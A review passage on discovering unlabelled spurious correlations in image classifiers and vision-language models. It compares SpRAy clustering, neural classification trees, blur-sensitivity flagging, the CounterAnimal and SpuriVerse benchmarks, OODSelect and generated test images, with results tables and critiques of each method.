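Worst-group accuracy requires a list of groups. Most of the evaluations so far defined the groups by a named feature, such as the background or a watermark. Without a named feature, nobody can tell which images belong to the minority groups, so worst-group and group-balanced accuracy are undefined.

Finding a classifier's lowest accuracy over every possible group doesn't help. The examples it gets wrong are themselves a group, so the lowest accuracy is 0% for every classifier that makes a mistake. A useful search has to find groups whose examples share a property that could also cause errors in new data.

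Datasets with group labels may also need a search for unknown biases. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* tested existing methods on several image datasets and found that the groups in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations present.

### Clustering what a network responds to

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is a four-step method for finding groups of images on which a network seems to use the same decision rule. Delzer and Bender used it to produce the automatic group labels in their comparison of mitigation methods.

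1. Make an attribution map for each image, which shows how much each part contributed to the network's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by working backwards from the output. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the shares of all the pixels add up to the output: f(x) = Σ R_i.
2. Measure how similar the maps are. For maps h_i and h_j, a common choice is exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones.
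3. Use these similarities to give each image a position in a space with few dimensions, where images with similar maps lie close together.
4. Find clusters in that space and decide which of them reflect a shortcut.

If a network recognises smiles by a watermark in some photographs and by the mouth in others, the two kinds of photograph should form separate clusters. The maps can also come from a deeper layer of the network, which can help when features such as texture and colour overlap in the image.

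Delzer and Bender checked SpRAy's labels against the true groups on their five tasks. The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to minority groups and how many of those assignments were correct. The correct counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | True minority images | Images SpRAy assigned to minority groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 20 | 21 | 19 |
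| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | 239 | 237 | 162 |

SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the spurious feature is the brightness of the whole background. On CelebA Smiling, more than two thirds of the images it assigned to the minority were majority images. The result for Camelyon17 looks better than it is, because SpRAy also mislabelled about a third of the images in the other class, where the two colour tints were equally common. Delzer and Bender got usable labels for only one of the two classes in symmetric Camelyon17, and none for asymmetric CelebA Smiling or either version of CelebA Blond.

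In some of these cases, SpRAy found a different pattern from the one it was meant to find. A few Camelyon17 images, all from the same class, had a black bar across part of the picture. SpRAy grouped the images by this bar and missed the colour tint. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they needed labels for tint and gender. Someone looking for unknown biases could count them as discoveries. The black bar did predict the class, and Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour did too. But they had no labels for either feature, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy the network lost when the feature was misleading.

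SpRAy also required a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed greatly in size, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and drew the clusters by hand. They also had to choose the network layer by trial and error. Background brightness was clearest in a middle layer, while finding the features in the other datasets usually required one of the last two layers. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the bias could have got the same results.

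### Groups from training errors

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, identify groups from a network's mistakes, as Just Train Twice (JTT) does, but build them into the network. Their method, neural classification trees, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training examples the classifier got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. With two classes, this gives four branches, and the next round trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. When the finished network classifies a new bird as a waterbird, it also indicates whether the bird resembles the easy waterbirds or the hard ones.

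Garg and colleagues calculate when the mistakes should point to the minority. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training examples, and the network's answer departs from the spurious feature in a share ε of cases. Then

share of minority examples among the mistakes = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the share is 72%, compared with 5% in the whole training set. If the network follows the spurious feature less closely, with ε = 0.2, the share drops to 17%. The method therefore finds minority examples best when the first network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the minority examples are easy to learn.

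On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people captured 73.3% of the blond men. But the easy branch kept only 74.2% of the blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to 1 in the training data. If most of the other blond women went to the hard branch, it would contain several times as many women as men. So a high capture rate doesn't mean that someone looking through the branch would notice what its members had in common.

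The table compares worst-group accuracy across methods. GEORGE clusters the features of a standard network, and ExMap clusters attribution maps, as SpRAy does. Garg and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | none | 92.5% | 84.4% |
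| Neural classification trees | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

These are large gains for methods that use no group labels. Garg and colleagues also chose their settings without labels, by using the branches as substitute groups. However, tuning on the balanced Waterbirds validation set gives a method some information about the test. CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way, so the result there is more convincing. On a digit task in which the digit 8 was rare in training, the trees did no better than standard training (93.7% and 93.9%).

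### Predictions that change when the image is blurred

JTT has to stop training its first network before it memorises the minority examples, and researchers usually use group labels to choose when. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a signal that is available after training. By then, the network may classify all its training images correctly, but Kumar argues that it fits the majority with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions one by one. The memorised answers should be more sensitive to perturbation.

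Kumar blurs every training image and flags the ones whose predicted label changes. He then retrains the network, sampling the flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. The method doesn't need group labels, early stopping or a threshold.

| Group in Waterbirds | Training images | Flagged | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, flagged groups balanced | Accuracy, true groups balanced |
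|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups. The method achieved about four fifths of the gain possible with group labels for the worst group, but only about a quarter for landbirds on water. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 were from minority groups. Kumar argues that wrongly flagging the other 293 does little harm, because giving extra weight to a majority image matters less than missing a minority one.

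Kumar's explanation may be wrong. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine details but leaves broad shapes and colours. In Waterbirds, it probably obscures the bird more than the background. A network that used both bird and background would then lose the evidence for the right answer on minority images but keep it on majority images, even if it had memorised nothing. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as the metal token in the chest X-rays, the same blur might remove the shortcut and flag the majority images instead. Testing other alterations on datasets with other kinds of bias would distinguish these explanations.

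Kumar acknowledges that the evidence is limited to one dataset and one training run. He didn't compare the method with other ways of inferring groups or test other amounts of blur.

### Discovery methods tested on familiar biases

The researchers tested all three methods on biases they already knew about, because they needed true groups to score the results. This makes the task easier. A researcher who knows that the background matters can choose a suitable blur, stop adjusting the clusters when they match the background, and leave out datasets on which nothing works, but someone with a new dataset can't do any of this.

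*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) shows how prior knowledge of a bias can enter even a method that uses no data. It splits part of the weights of CLIP, the image-and-caption model, into 4,096 components and describes each one in words. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to "background" or "location", and the method removes every component rated 3 or higher. The paper tests the edited model on Waterbirds. Someone therefore had to suspect backgrounds beforehand, and the same procedure would have missed a bias involving watermarks.

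A harder test would hide the bias from the people searching for it. Datasets with several planted biases would be especially useful, because a method could find one and miss another, as JTT did on UrbanCars.

Researchers have also tried to avoid the need for labels by predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled shifted data, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail when the groups have a strong spurious correlation. One likely reason is that a network following a shortcut can be just as confident when the shortcut is wrong. When the benchmark instead applied five of the methods separately to each category of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

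### Models whose training data nobody can inspect

When a model is pretrained, its training data may also be unknown. With Waterbirds, anyone can count how often each kind of bird appears on a water background in the training set. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs that its developer hasn't released, so outsiders can't count how often a feature accompanied a label. Without those counts, they can't identify the minority groups in the training data or measure the strength of a correlation.

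An evaluator also can't be sure that the test images are new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. If the pretraining data contained images similar to the test images, a good score might not be evidence of generalisation.

Evaluators can still test such models on groups they define themselves. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible labels, so it needs no training on the task. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it this way on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of the landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that when CLIP had to label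 pictures as either crabs or spiders, it was right about only 42% of spiders on a beach. CLIP had never trained on either dataset, so it must have learned to associate these animals with their backgrounds in pretraining.

### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds and the beach spiders test associations that people could easily guess. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal in 2024 to find associations that specifically affect CLIP. As *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, the dataset has photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app where people record wildlife. The "common" part shows each animal against a usual background, and the "uncommon" part against an unusual one. Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that made a marked difference to CLIP's accuracy.

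Such a selection can show that CLIP has weaknesses, but it can also make other models seem more robust than they are. Suppose two models are each misled by 10 out of 100 backgrounds, and only two of these backgrounds mislead both. On a benchmark made from the 10 backgrounds that mislead the first model, the first model fails on all 10 and the second fails on two. A benchmark made from the second model's 10 would reverse the result, although the two models are equally robust.

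*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that a standard CLIP model scored 83.5% on the common part of CounterAnimal and 68.0% on the uncommon part, a gap of 15.5 points. BioCLIP, which was trained on images of organisms, scored 82.5% and 78.4%, a gap of 4.1 points. BioCLIP may depend less on backgrounds or recognize the animals better. But it may also use different shortcuts, which CounterAnimal would miss because it was built around CLIP's mistakes.

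The seriousness of this problem depends on how many shortcuts different models share. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lost on each ImageNet class when the usual spurious cues were weak. The average correlation between two models' losses across classes was 0.69, so a class on which one model loses a lot of accuracy is often a class on which another does too. But one model's losses account for only about half the variation in another's.

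Individual classes can differ much more. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle photographs but left the turtles unchanged. Accuracy fell by 73.8 points for ResNet-50, 53.8 for CLIP, 35.4 for EfficientNet and 30.8 for a vision transformer. Judging by the percentages, there were only 65 photographs, but the drops for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer differ by about 28 photographs.

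CounterAnimal's gap may not measure reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the gaps originally reported for CLIP models can't be attributed solely to background cues. The photographs differ in other ways too. For example, a ptarmigan's color changes with the background, since the bird is usually white on snow and brown on grass.

Another result in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* supports this objection. When CLIP received only the foreground, it scored 81.6% on the common part and 68.4% on the uncommon part. If backgrounds had caused the whole gap, removing them should have closed it, but 13.2 of the 15.5 points remained. However, some background may have remained in the foreground images, because the automatic separation of animal and background seems to have been unreliable. With only the background, CLIP still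 scored 70.2% on the common part, which is so high that some of the animals, or at least their outlines, were probably still visible.

Later benchmarks depend less on one model's mistakes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 classes, from bullfrogs to dishwashers, on every background in its set, including water, snow, forest, desert and rooms. An evaluator can then look for the combinations of class and background that each model handles poorly. However, the scenes are artificial.

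*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) groups CounterAnimal's real photographs into pairs of similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier on photographs in which each animal appears on only one kind of background. The test set contains the reverse combinations of animal and background, and a held-out fifth of the training combinations for comparison. This gives every model the same known bias in the final stage of training, whatever it learned before. The design still doesn't separate the effect of snow from that of white plumage.

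### Tests of vision-language models

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary language, so researchers can look for shortcuts in many tasks at once. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examined questions that one such model, GPT-4o, had answered wrongly and identified 124 kinds of spurious correlation behind the errors. The best of 15 models tested on the resulting benchmark scored 37.1%.

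The benchmark has the same selection problem as CounterAnimal. Its questions are based on GPT-4o's errors, so GPT-4o was bound to do badly on them. But here the other models did badly too, so they shared many of GPT-4o's weaknesses. The result applies to models from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, perhaps partly because their training data include the benchmark.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), on examples of spurious correlations. It varied the share of these examples in steps from 0% to 100% and tested the models on kinds of correlation that hadn't appeared in training. Accuracy on the spurious examples rose, which suggests that the models had learned something general about avoiding misleading cues. But accuracy on ordinary examples fell, and the paper suggests that the models may have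 found a new shortcut. They may have learned to avoid the obvious answer, as some methods did on VQA-CP.

*From What to How* (2025) searched for unknown failures inside CLIP itself. An automatic step flags internal components that contribute much more than expected to confident predictions of a class, and people then check what each component responds to. This revealed over 220 failures of four kinds:

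- words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- text that appears in the image
- spurious visual features

The paper then measured how well models could distinguish real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue. CLIP was more robust to spurious visual features than ordinary linear classifiers, but it did much worse with ambiguous words and text in images. Larger versions of CLIP were more robust.

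Unlike the tests on Waterbirds, this search found failures that nobody had specified in advance. We can't tell how many it missed, since there is no complete list of failures to compare with. The results also suggest that a list of biases from older image classifiers would be incomplete for CLIP, because a classifier without text input can't confuse two meanings of "crane".

### Does ordinary accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

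Unknown biases would matter less if a model's in-distribution accuracy predicted its accuracy on shifted data. Several studies have plotted these two accuracies against each other for many models and found that the points often lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Where this holds, someone who wanted a robust model could choose the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy without naming any groups.

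In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of data in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, with one dataset in each pair for training and in-distribution testing and the other for testing under distribution shift. They found four patterns.

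- Shifted accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy, as when networks trained on clip art classified sketches.
- Networks had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different shifted accuracy, as when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.
- Shifted accuracy was close to zero whatever the in-distribution accuracy, as when networks trained on infographics classified quick line drawings.
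- The two accuracies had no clear relationship, as for two of the camera-trap sites that Beery and colleagues had studied.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw networks with better in-distribution accuracy do systematically worse on shifted data. They conclude that maximising in-distribution accuracy is still a good strategy. In-distribution accuracy predicted shifted accuracy better than any other measure they could compute from a single dataset. Accuracy on another shifted dataset was an even better predictor, so testing on several sources is worthwhile even if none of them matches the eventual deployment.

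This is good evidence about what usually happens when someone fine-tunes a pretrained network, but it doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts. In the second and fourth patterns, choosing a network by in-distribution accuracy would be little better than choosing at random. Wenzel and colleagues averaged over each shifted dataset, which can hide a group on which better networks do worse.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that overall accuracy on shifted data often hides a drop in accuracy on part of it. Suppose, for example, that a shortcut helps on 80% of the shifted images and misleads on the other 20%. As models get better at the original task, their accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on the first group and falls from 60% to 40% on the second. Their overall accuracy on the shifted images still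 rises, from 68% to 80%.

Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find the small part of a dataset where otherwise accurate models tend to fail. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from another, and looked for examples that the best models in the first setting tended to get wrong in the second. The researchers separated out the examples that models misclassified most, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with images that are simply hard to classify.

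They found such subsets in several widely used benchmarks and report that the examples in them have something recognisable in common. This matters because a search through thousands of examples could find some on which better models do worse by chance. The pattern should also hold for models that were not used to select the examples.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If a photograph of a wolf has the label "dog", a better model is more likely to predict "wolf", which the test counts as an error. Users of OODSelect should therefore check the labels in a subset before concluding that the subset reveals a shortcut.

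OODSelect can be used when the biases are unknown, but it needs labelled data from the new setting and many models. If all the models were trained on data from the same two hospitals, the subsets it selects will reflect what the models learned from that data, and a model trained on different data may fail on other examples.

### Generating test images for each model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, instead create new test images for each model. They start with an ordinary test image and use an image generator called VQGAN to alter it step by step, making the tested model less likely to classify it correctly. After each step, they use a majority vote of three large pretrained models, including CLIP, to check whether the image still shows the same class. If it fails the check, they stop and keep the last version that passed. Otherwise they continue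 for up to 50 steps.

The score compares accuracy on the altered images with accuracy on the original ones:

FMR = (accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images) × 100%

The table shows some of the results on ImageNet. AugMix mixes several altered copies of each training image, and discrete adversarial training (DAT) trains on images altered to mislead the network.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | FMR |
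|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.3% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 76.2% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.7% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, DAT | 76.6% | 52.6% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 45.4% | 55.4% |
| Swin transformer | 81.7% | 54.9% | 67.3% |

Training on stylised images gave no advantage here. On ImageNet-C, a fixed collection of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images, the same network had scored 45.2%, compared with 39.2% for a network with standard training. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that researchers have fitted their methods to fixed benchmarks. Using new images for each test makes such fitting harder, and it doesn't require anyone to name a bias first.

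But the test is closer to an adversarial attack than to a change of hospital or scenery, because it searches for alterations that cause a particular model to make mistakes. A low FMR doesn't identify the feature the model relied on or show how often similar images would occur in use. The test also uses different images for each model, so one set may be harder than another.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several biases, including that the generator limits which images the test can contain. They repeated the evaluation with four other generators and got similar results. ResNet-50's FMR ranged from 39.7% to 42.4%, and the methods that had done clearly better still did so. But they left DAT out of this check. DAT uses VQGAN to alter its training images, so its high score in the main test may partly come from training on the generator's output.

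The panel is a more serious source of bias. Zhang and colleagues concede that the scores depend on how well the panel recognises each class, and that CLIP's uneven training data make some classes harder to recognise than others. They argue that a varied panel reduces this problem and is still better than a fixed dataset. The panel can also share a shortcut with the model being tested. If the generator gradually replaced the water behind a waterbird with forest, a panel that relied on backgrounds might stop classifying the image as a waterbird. The process would then end, and the test would leave out the images that could have revealed the shortcut. CLIP's results on Waterbirds suggest that this could happen.

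Zhang and colleagues also warn that the panel may do badly in specialised fields such as medical imaging, and suggest adding models trained for the field. But those models may have been trained on data from the same hospitals as the model being tested. Radiologists could judge a random sample of the accepted and rejected images to estimate how often the panel is wrong.
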